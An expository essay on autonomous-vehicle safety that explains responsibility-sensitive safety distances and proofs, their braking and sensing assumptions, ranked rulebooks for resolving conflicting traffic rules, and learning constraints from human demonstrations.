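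Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is based on the duty of care, a principle of tort law that requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The law doesn't define reasonable care in metres, so RSS supplies an interpretation. This interpretation has to agree with human judgements of fault, and engineers have to be able to prove that a car follows it. It also has to let the car drive normally. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else needed to adjust their speed would be careful but would rarely manage to merge in heavy traffic.

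The model formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take extra care wherever something could be hidden from view.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Under the third rule, for example, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction, if it has room to stop.

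### Safe distance, dangerous situation, proper response

For each rule, RSS defines a safe distance. When cars are closer than that, the situation is dangerous and the car must carry out a specified action, called the proper response.

For the first rule, the worst case is that the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is speeding up. The rear car takes a moment to react and then brakes less sharply than the front car. It still stops in time if the gap was at least

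$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r$, $v_f$ | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each |
| $\rho$ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
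| $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ | The most the rear car may accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | The least it must brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ | Assumed limit on the front car's braking | 8 m/s² |

With these values, the rear car covers 21 m during its response time, reaches 22 m/s, and needs another 60.5 m to stop. The front car covers 25 m before it stops, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. The two-second rule, which Mobileye describes as the human driver's version of this formula, gives 40 m.

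If the gap falls below 56.5 m, the rear car may do anything for one second except accelerate faster than 2 m/s². It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance shrinks as the car slows, so brief braking is often enough.

### Why the rear car never hits the front one

The proof uses induction, showing that each stretch of driving ends in a condition from which the next can safely begin.

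1. A stopped car may set off only if the gap is safe, so the first stretch starts safely.
2. While the gap stays safe, the cars can't collide, because a gap has to become unsafe before it can reach zero.
3. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is equal to the safe distance. The formula already allows for the worst that can follow, so the proper response prevents a collision.
4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. In both cases the argument starts again, and it can repeat for as long as the car drives.

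Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that this lets the car answer a question about the future using only the current gap and speeds. The car can also check each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest result. That would not work if, for example, the rules also made cars speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because a car might then have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

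Hasuo also stresses an assumption in the third step, that the front car can brake harder than the rear car's minimum. The gap is then smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so the formula has to cover only those two moments. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show what can go wrong when this assumption fails. Suppose the front car has poor brakes and manages only 3 m/s², while the rear car brakes at 8. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well before the front car does. But the rear car gets 5 m closer before its better brakes take effect, so if it started 3 m behind, it would hit the front car before stopping. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula for such cases.

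Under this assumption, Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a computer theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to verify that the formula prevents collisions between cars driving in the same direction. They also proved that it gives the shortest safe distance, because with any smaller gap, some permitted sequence of accelerating and braking ends in a crash. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. A monitor derived from the proof raised an alarm at that step, before the crash. Their model leaves out tyre friction, and they have not yet verified the rules for sideways movement.

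### Cars alongside, oncoming and crossing

Two cars side by side have no gap between them along the road, but they are usually safe. Under RSS, a situation is therefore dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. Suppose each car may drift towards the other, gaining sideways speed at 0.5 m/s² for one second, and must then slow that drift at 1 m/s². Each moves 0.375 m, so they need 0.75 m between them, plus a small allowance for normal wobble.

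The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop drifting, and a car that closes in from behind has to brake.

When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both have to brake, and RSS requires harder braking from the car on the wrong side of the road. With the values above, the safe distance is 163 m. At a junction, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's route. If that car is already in the way, the car with priority has to brake.

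Under the fifth rule, if another driver doesn't respond properly, the car must look for an evasive manoeuvre that avoids a crash, but it may only use one that lets it keep responding properly to everyone else.

### Who chooses the numbers?

The speeds in the formula come from measurements, but someone has to choose the other values.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
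| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car treated as stationary | 81.5 m |

A faster computer or better brakes can justify a shorter distance, but the rear car can't know how hard the front car will brake. Treating the front car as stationary removes this uncertainty but requires a longer gap. If every car is 5 m long, increasing the gap from 56.5 m to 81.5 m reduces the number of cars a lane can carry from about 1,170 an hour to 830.

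Assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² keeps traffic moving, but some cars can brake harder. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 5 m less than the formula allows for. A rear car that responded as slowly and braked as gently as the rules permit would hit it at about 23 km/h. Choosing 8 instead of 10 shortens the required gap by 5 m and accepts a small chance of this crash. The car may not shorten the gap further to make better progress while driving, but whoever chose the number had already weighed progress against risk.

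Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, adds that the values should reflect local culture, because what counts as a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy. Local habits help predict how other drivers will behave, but they are a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable. If all the drivers in a place followed too closely, their habit would justify a car that does the same.

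### Can mileage prove safety instead?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it is impractical to let self-driving cars drive until their record shows that they are safe. They estimate that human driving causes one fatality per million hours and want self-driving cars to cause only one per billion hours, a target they took partly from aviation standards. A billion hours at 30 mph is 30 billion miles, and they argue that any change to the driving software would mean starting again.

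The distance they give is too short. A car that causes one fatality per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of causing none in its first billion hours, so a clean record at that point would be weak evidence. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the cars would need to drive about 90 billion miles without a fatality. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND also found that the distance could reach hundreds of billions of miles.

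But most of that distance comes from the target of making deaths a thousand times rarer. By the same estimate, showing that a car is no deadlier than human drivers would take 90 million miles without a fatality. Injuries are more common, so they are quicker to measure. Weast, who worked at Mobileye's parent company Intel, puts the human rate at one injury accident per 50,000 hours. If 1,000 cars drove eight hours a day for 19 days without injuring anyone, that could show they were at least as safe. Test driving can therefore check whether a car is about as safe as human drivers and quickly expose a bad one, but it can't show that deaths are a thousand times rarer. A low injury rate on easy roads may also be weak evidence of how a car handles rare, difficult situations.

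Simulated miles are cheaper, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator that is accurate for one policy may be wrong for the next. Suppose a new policy occasionally makes an odd move that confuses human drivers. If the old policy never made that move, nobody will have checked whether the simulated drivers react to it realistically.

An advantage of RSS is that its proof still holds when the driving policy changes, as long as the distance check and the response stay the same. But the proof depends on assumptions about brakes, roads and sensors, and only data can show how often those are wrong.

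### Ice, slopes and unknown brakes

Koopman and colleagues examine these assumptions in an Intel-funded project. A car's hardest possible braking depends on its tyres, the road surface and the slope. A car whose tyres allow 4 m/s² on the flat can brake at only about 3 m/s² on a 10% downhill slope, which adds 20 m to the safe distance in the example. On a bend, turning uses part of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking. Worn or overheated brakes reduce a car's braking further.

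The front car's braking is even harder to judge. Its owner may have fitted better tyres, and how hard it brakes depends partly on the driver's leg strength. The front car may also brake on a cleared strip of road while the car behind slides on the ice beside it.

To show how much this matters, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The table gives the results for a front car that can brake at up to 1 g, or 9.8 m/s². Each distance assumes the weakest braking in its range.

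| Rear car's minimum braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | 695.3 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 52.4 m |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 40.5 m |

A car that always allowed for ice would stay nearly 700 m behind the vehicle ahead on a dry summer's day, while one that always assumed good grip would be unsafe in winter. Some events break the assumptions whatever the settings, such as a boulder that stops the front car instantly or a front car that slides backwards down an icy hill.

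Measurement errors can also make the calculated safe distance too short. If the front car is travelling at 19 m/s when the sensors report 20, the safe distance in the earlier example is 2.4 m longer than the rear car calculates. Engineers can add a margin for typical errors, but Koopman and colleagues note that there is always some chance of a run of very wrong readings.

As a remedy, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry road or a hill with ice patches, and proving the distance safe for the worst case within each. The car must then recognise which set applies. It might switch to the icy settings before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has not detected any ice. This makes the distances usable, but the guarantee now depends on the car judging the conditions correctly. Koopman and colleagues accept that and consider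 it easier to manage, partly because engineers can test each set on a track. They also suggest that a new car could begin at under 20 km/h in most conditions and drive faster only in those that engineers have tested.

### Pedestrians and hidden hazards

For pedestrians, RSS uses the same method with different values. Suppose someone is standing on a residential street, takes half a second to respond, and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². They could move 50 cm before stopping, so an approaching car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them.

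In other situations, priority matters more than distance. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that they will stay on the pavement. If they step out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If they step out closer than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS. With the braking values used earlier, a car needs 46 m to stop from 50 km/h and 23 m from 30 km/h. A child who runs out 30 m ahead is therefore much safer with the slower car, though neither car would be at fault under RSS.

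Hidden road users raise the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that nobody hidden behind a parked vehicle will jump out, because otherwise it could barely move along a street of parked cars. Koopman and colleagues agree that treating every parked car as if it hid a child would cause gridlock, but they want the car to use context as people do. For example, it should slow down sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and drive more cautiously on a street full of children than on the same street at night.

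On motorways, the car in front may hide a stationary vehicle. If the car in front swerves at the last moment, the car behind may have no time to stop. To be safe from this, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would need a gap of at least 45 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that drivers often keep much less, so RSS lets the car assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance too. They concede that if this assumption is wrong and the car behind crashes, no one may be clearly responsible.

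### Responsible under RSS, or actually to blame?

RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly, which can differ from ordinary blame. Suppose the assumed limit on braking is 8 m/s², and a driver with another car close behind brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child. If the car behind then hits the car in front, the front driver broke the rule by braking harder than the limit. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) similarly criticizes RSS because it can assign responsibility badly when someone departs from the proper response and other road users benefit.

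Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* discusses a junction case in which a driver pushes in without priority and the car with priority fails to brake. Under RSS, the car with priority may be the only one held responsible, while most people would also blame the driver who pushed in. Mobileye replies that this makes its own cars more careful, since they can never excuse a crash by claiming they had priority. That is a good reason to use the rule for controlling a car, but a court would still need a fuller account of what each driver did.

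### When the car doesn't see

The proof also assumes that the car detects its surroundings correctly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, RSS can't guarantee even the first rule.

Weast replies that most sensing errors don't matter. Missing an object 50 m from the road doesn't change what the car has to do, so engineers should count only the errors that would prevent a proper response. To guard against those errors, Weast proposes two separate systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100 million hours. Engineers could then test each system over a manageable distance instead of testing the pair over an enormous one.

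The calculation depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If fog or heavy snow causes 1% of each system's failures and affects both at once, the systems fail together about once in a million hours. That is a hundred times as often as Weast's figure and ten times as often as the stated goal of one failure in 10 million hours.

### IEEE 2846 and the use of RSS today

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind models like RSS. IEEE (2022) describes it as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions that developers of self-driving systems have to consider. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether a car should expect people to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only to do what is reasonably foreseeable from experience. According to IEEE (2023), the officers of the group behind the standard in early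 2023 came from Uber, Waymo and Zoox, so interest in the approach extends beyond Mobileye.

The standard lists what developers must make assumptions about, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, gives methods for choosing and checking the values. An amendment published in May 2026 covers more situations and kinds of road user (IEEE, 2026). In China, an industry alliance has based a standard directly on RSS, including its definitions of safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response.

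Mobileye uses RSS in its own self-driving cars. Its main published check of the rules covers 37 types of situation that account for 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles in the US. For each type, Mobileye asks whether responsibility under RSS matches what a person would judge. This tests whether the rules are reasonable, but it doesn't measure how often cars that follow them crash.

Some developers, including Eberhart and colleagues, use the formulas to detect when the gap is about to become unsafe, then switch to a simpler controller. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how other vehicles will move, estimates the limits on acceleration and braking from recorded traffic instead of fixing them in advance. This makes its predictions less cautious, but emergency braking is rare in recordings, so the method could set the limit on a front car's braking too low.

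*ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS to create difficult tests. It treats the usual distances as too cautious for this purpose, so it also calculates the smallest gap at which a crash is avoidable if both cars react instantly and brake as hard as possible. For a car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, the example values give a safe distance of 92 m. With instant reactions and both cars braking at 8 m/s², the smallest gap is 14 m. Between these distances, the car can still avoid a crash but has little room for error.

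*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) applies the formula to a car that sends some of its route calculations to a roadside computer. This saves energy but lengthens the response time. In the earlier example, the safe distance is 56.5 m if the response takes 1 second over the network, and 40.4 m if it takes 0.5 seconds on board. If switching back to the on-board computer takes 0.1 seconds, the car has to switch before the gap falls below 43.5 m.

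Between 43.5 m and 56.5 m, the car is in what Dehler and colleagues call a guarded state. It keeps using the roadside computer but runs its own planner at a low rate, ready to take over. They tested the method in simulation and on a real car, and report that it was safer than earlier ways of sharing the work, but that the car could not use the roadside computer as often.

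## What should a machine do when its rules conflict?

Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in a car's lane, beside a double line that the car may not cross. The car must either break that rule or wait until the truck leaves, which could take hours. Most drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go around, but some software cannot. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a planner that looks up the traffic rules for each scene and removes every manoeuvre that would break one. In a no-passing zone, it disables lane changes for overtaking, so the car would stay behind the truck.

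A priority order lets the car break the line rule without also letting it drive too close to someone on the road.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes rulebooks, the format that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules. Each rule gives a trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and rises as the violation gets more serious.

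The scores matter most when the car has to break a rule. If a speed rule scores 1 for any speeding, a car that has to speed has no reason to do it briefly. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time above the limit instead. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes. Under a rulebook, the car can always look for the least bad option, whereas a hard constraint can rule out every option.

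Trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, *x* violates some higher-ranked rule less:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Rules ranked in a single line from most to least important form the lexicographic order from the first section, in which a lower rule only breaks ties. But a rulebook needs only a pre-order, in which two rules can also have equal rank or no ranking relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two unranked rules. Engineers may combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes an ordinary weighted reward as a rulebook in which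 every rule has the same rank.

### Three ways to deal with the truck

Suppose the truck's driver is unloading beside it, and the car can wait, pass wide or pass close. The scores below are made up. The weighted total adds 10 points for each metre of missing clearance, 1 point for each second over the line and 1 point for each second of delay, so the lowest total is best.

| Trajectory | Too close to people | Too close to vehicles | Time over the line | Delay | Weighted total |
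|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 s | 120 |
| Pass wide | 0 | 0 | 8 s | 5 s | 13 |
| Pass narrowly | 0.3 m | 0.2 m | 3 s | 3 s | **11** |

The weighted sum selects the narrow pass because the seven seconds saved make up for driving too close to the driver and the truck. Raising the weight on clearance to people above 17 points per metre would fix this case by making the wide pass better. But if oncoming traffic holds up the wide pass for another minute and leaves a gap for the narrow one, the weight has to be above 217.

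A priority order that puts people first and vehicles second rules out the narrow pass in both cases. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule against delay, the car then waits for as long as the truck stays. If the order of those two rules is reversed, the car passes wide, but it would also cross a double line to save one second behind a slow tractor.

Censi and colleagues avoid this in their own blocked-lane example by dividing progress into two rules. They rank a yes-or-no rule against being blocked above lane-keeping, and a rule about route length below it. In the truck case, the car could then cross the line to get past an obstacle but not to save time. But the software would have to distinguish a parked truck from the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, since passing the queue would be dangerous.

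### Finding the best trajectory

The most direct method is to solve one level at a time. The planner finds the lowest possible score on the top rule, keeps only the trajectories that achieve it, and then does the same for the next rule. With delay above the line, the planner rejects the narrow pass at the first level, keeps both remaining options at the second, and selects the wide pass at the third.

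*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that first tries to satisfy every rule, using control barrier functions for clearances. If that is impossible, it relaxes the lowest-ranked rules, violating them as little as it can, and moves up the ranking only when it has to. When a pedestrian steps into the lane, for example, the car gives up its minimum speed or leaves its lane before it gives up avoiding a collision. Researchers call this general approach minimum-violation planning. Xiao and colleagues also use it to judge recorded drives. A drive fails if the planner can find a trajectory that violates the rules less, given their ranking.

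Both methods may have to solve several problems for each decision, so engineers often look for weights that give the same answer in one step. This is easy if each rule is scored only as broken or unbroken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that double with each step up in priority to measure how badly a car violates a rulebook. Four rules in a strict order get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others together.

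Doubling fails when the rules measure the degree of a violation. If passing a pedestrian 1 cm too closely saves 100 points on lower-priority rules, the weight on clearance has to exceed 10,000 points per metre to prevent the pass. At 1 mm, it has to exceed 100,000. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that, in general, no finite weight is large enough for every possible difference.

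### When do weights give the right answer?

A planner only needs to find the best trajectory, not rank them all correctly. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, work out when a weighted sum of objectives identifies that trajectory. Their proofs cover convex problems, where any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall.

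The answer depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose the car gains 10 points for each metre it moves inside the required clearance. If the penalty is *w* points per metre, any *w* above 10 keeps the car out completely. If the penalty is *w* times the square of the distance, going *v* metres inside changes the score by

$$10v - wv^2$$

which is highest at *v* = 5/*w*. A weight of 100 leaves the car 5 cm inside the limit, and a weight of 1,000 leaves it 5 mm inside. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove the general version: proportional penalties can reproduce the priority order exactly, while squared penalties cannot do so at any finite weight if the car would gain by breaking the limit. The same group's earlier planner, in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), used squared penalties.

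Engineers commonly give each level of rules a much larger penalty weight than the level below, for example 100 for safety, 10 for law and 1 for comfort. Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated weights for eleven types of traffic situation in the nuPlan simulator and found that the three weights were nearly equal in nine of them. A penalty has to be larger than what the car would gain by breaking the rule, so safety needs no larger weight than comfort when the rules don't conflict.

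But these weights soon stopped working. None of the 14 sampled episodes had a single set of weights that was right at every sampled moment. In one episode recorded every tenth of a second, the weights for one moment were still right at the next in only 9 of 82 cases. They usually failed because different rules had started to limit the car. A car that drives with fixed weights may therefore follow the intended order at one moment and break it at the next.

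Solving level by level avoids the problem but is slow. In these unoptimised prototypes, it took a median of 10.9 seconds per decision, compared with 1.1 seconds for the weighted sum. A car needs a decision about every tenth of a second. A version that used weights and switched to the slower method when it detected a problem took 6.1 seconds, and its check missed 45% of the moments when the weights had failed.

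The slower method improved safety in simulation. With a simpler planner that gave every rule the same weight, the car overlapped other vehicles in seven of 16 scenarios. Solving level by level eliminated the overlap in six of these and nearly eliminated it in the seventh, though it caused a small overlap in one other scenario. Comfort violations rose about sevenfold, as expected when comfort ranks last.

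Solving level by level can also fail when the problem is not convex, which is common in real driving. The planner works on the top rule without considering the lower ones, so it may settle on a trajectory that leaves no good options for them. Penlington and colleagues instead keep all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually shrink the weights on the lower rules as the planner searches.

They tested this on recorded traffic from Waymo. In 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, the two methods tied. In two others, the level-by-level planner left the road and stopped. The researchers also built 15 versions of a scenario much like the truck example, in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam while the lane to the left is free. Their rulebook ranks arrival above lane-keeping, so the car should change lanes. It did so in 14 versions with the new method and in none with the old one.

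The new method did better under the priority order in 13 of the 15 versions. In one of the other two, the vehicle cutting in forced the car onto the shoulder. But averaged over all 15, the new method had higher violations of the three most important rules, including collision avoidance, than the old planner. The old planner would therefore rank higher if the priority order were applied to these averages, so the result depends on whether the order applies to each trip or to the average.

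### Do people agree with the order?

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook with human judgements. Sixty-five experienced drivers watched pairs of simulated drives and picked the more reasonable one, giving 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. Experts had written and ordered the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing the answers. The rulebook matched the group's preference on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. The typical participant matched the group's preference on 84.1%.

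A weighted sum fitted to the answers did about as well, at 79.1%. But in one pair it rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, while the rulebook and 29 of 34 participants rated it as worse. Two models can therefore have almost the same accuracy but differ on the cases that matter most. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened, so some answers about collisions are unreliable.

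Chang and colleagues sorted 19 rules into groups and ranked the groups. This ranking matched 80.9% of the same preferences. When they chose a separate ranking for each scenario to fit people's answers, the figure rose to 86%. This shows that one ranking doesn't suit every situation, although rankings fitted to the answers will match them better anyway. In one scenario, pedestrians walked close to the car. The original ranking made the car swerve to restore the gap, but most people wanted it to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem.

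Which drive is preferred also depends on how engineers measure a violation. When Chang and colleagues counted a car as on the wrong side of the road only if its centre crossed over, the preferred drive changed in 69 pairs. Under that definition, a car could put nearly half its width over the double line beside the truck and still have a violation score of zero.

### Trivial differences at the top

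In one pair of drives that Helou and colleagues compared, the car either drove much too close to a vehicle on its right or went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above keeping clear of other vehicles, so the close pass counted as the better drive. All 14 participants preferred the drive that went slightly onto the wrong side.

This problem affects any strict order, because the smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it. It can be serious even among safety rules. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so that a car hits an obstacle in its lane instead of swerving into oncoming traffic. Similarly, the fifth rule of responsibility-sensitive safety requires a car to avoid a crash only if it can do so without causing another.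 But if applied strictly, Censi and colleagues' order would also have the car accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a light scrape that would be its own fault.

Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a high rule if it is below a threshold learned from data. Wongpiromsarn gives a version for planning, when the car doesn't yet know what other people will do:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\, 0\}$$

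Here $r_\tau$ is the uncertain violation score of trajectory τ, ρ turns it into a single measure of risk, such as the average or the worst case, and γ is the threshold. All trajectories with risk below γ tie on that rule, so the machine compares them on the next rule.

The threshold should be measured from a fixed level, because ignoring small differences between trajectories can leave the car with no best choice. Suppose the engineer instead tells the car to ignore any difference under 10 cm between two trajectories, and three passes intrude on a clearance by 0, 8 and 16 cm, each faster than the one before. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because the 8 cm differences are ignored and the faster pass wins, but the first beats the third because it intrudes 16 cm less. With a fixed threshold of 10 cm, the first two tie at zero and the third scores 6 cm, so the car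 takes the second, which is faster than the first. Wongpiromsarn proves that thresholds of this kind never produce such cycles.

However, thresholds bring trade-offs back. With the 10 cm threshold, the car will intrude by 9 cm to save one second but won't intrude by 11 cm to save ten minutes. Lower-ranked rules can use up all the intrusion the threshold allows, so choosing it means deciding how much clearance the car may give up, or how much risk it may take, for speed and comfort.

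The best defence of thresholds is that they limit this trade-off. In a weighted sum, enough time saved can make up for any loss of clearance, whereas a 10 cm threshold prevents lower-ranked rules from justifying a larger loss when the car has a trajectory that stays within the limit. A regulator can also inspect a 10 cm limit far more easily than a weight whose effect depends on everything else in the sum. Thresholds are therefore a reasonable repair, provided that the engineer sets them from evidence about harm. Censi and colleagues propose learning minimum clearances from local driving and argue that safety is secure as long as the safety rules stay at the top of the order. That holds only if the learned clearance is not itself a safety rule, since local drivers may habitually pass too close.

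### Rules left unranked

In Censi and colleagues' blocked-lane example, the car can either squeeze past the obstacle within its lane or cross the line to leave more room. Their first rulebook doesn't rank clearance against lane-keeping, so neither option is better under it. The car squeezes past if lane-keeping ranks higher and crosses the line if clearance does. They suggest that national regulations set the main priorities after public discussion and that developers set the rest.

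People's preferences are useful for some of these remaining choices. Helou and colleagues' rulebook could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because it did not rank room on the left against room on the right. For those pairs, the researchers used a small decision tree trained on people's answers. The fixed order still applied to every pair it could rank, so the decision tree could not make hitting a pedestrian acceptable.

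*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) applies a similar division to individual passengers. At a stop sign, the car must stop before the line, but it can brake early or late and stop nearer to the line or further from it. The researchers simulated a hundred trajectories that all obeyed the rule and learned each participant's preferences from their choices among them. This works well when the remaining options differ only in comfort. Beside the truck, the choice between squeezing past and crossing the line also affects the person unloading and any oncoming driver, so the passenger's preference alone is not enough.

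## Can a machine learn the limits themselves from people?

Most people would carry a full cup of coffee around an open laptop instead of over it, but few would think to write this rule down for a robot. A home has hundreds of limits like this, and many depend on the situation, since an empty cup could safely pass over the laptop. Driving limits also depend on the situation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a motorway, where a small gap may be acceptable in slow, heavy traffic but not at high speed in bad weather.

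Shields and rulebooks usually enforce limits that engineers write. A machine could instead infer some limits from what people do or from the behaviour they call unsafe.

### What a detour reveals

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers limits from recordings of people doing a task well. If someone passes up an easy way to earn more reward, such as a shorter route, a limit probably ruled it out.

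The program starts with no limits and trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible. It then compares the policy's behaviour with the recordings and marks as off-limits something the policy does but the person avoids. It trains the policy again under this limit and repeats both steps until the policy behaves like the person.

Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and limits can explain the same recordings. A detour, for example, might mean that the shorter route is off limits or that the person enjoys the walk. Engineers therefore usually have to supply the reward, and most methods keep it fixed and infer only the limits.

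Suppose a person carries a cup across a room that a robot's map divides into three rows of four squares. They start at the left end of the middle row and want to reach the right end, with squares B and C in between. The straight route takes three moves, but the person walks along the top row, which takes five. There is a laptop on B that the map doesn't show.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people usually, but not always, choose routes with a high reward. If *C* is a possible set of limits and $R(\xi)$ is the reward for route ξ, the chance that someone takes that route is

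$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi')}}$$

If each move subtracts 1 point and we count only routes of up to five moves that visit no square twice, there are 13 routes, one straight and 12 detours. The straight route is about 7.4 times as likely as any one detour.

| Squares off-limits | Routes left | Chance of the person's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 5% |
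| B | 4 | 25% |
| C | 4 | 25% |
| B and C | 2 | 50% |
| B, C and the bottom row | 1 | 100% |

Four sets of limits explain the detour better than no limit does, and the correct one, B alone, is not the best fit. Each extra limit removes other routes and makes the person's own route look more likely, so forbidding everything the person didn't do always fits best. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one limit at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little.

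Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use recordings of different tasks instead. A real limit should hold across tasks. For example, a kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If the person later carries a full cup from the top row to the bottom row through C, C can't be off-limits.

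The same reasoning can rule out a true limit. If one recording shows someone carelessly carrying coffee over B, Scobee and Sastry's method can no longer learn that B is off-limits, because it learns only limits that hold in every recording.

In a test on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three squares outside it. A lower stopping threshold would have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of more false limits.

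### What the recordings leave open

A machine can't learn a limit from watching people if nobody would gain by breaking it. In another test, on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, Scobee and Sastry's method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because the goal was to the right and hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed. This did no harm in that task, but a robot that later had to go left could break the rule.

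Recordings also don't show whether people must not do something or can't do it. If a car never exceeds 100 km/h, there may be a speed limit, or its engine may be weak. Even if the robot learns to avoid B, it may have learned to avoid that part of the room instead of the laptop. It would then carry coffee over the laptop if someone moved it to C.

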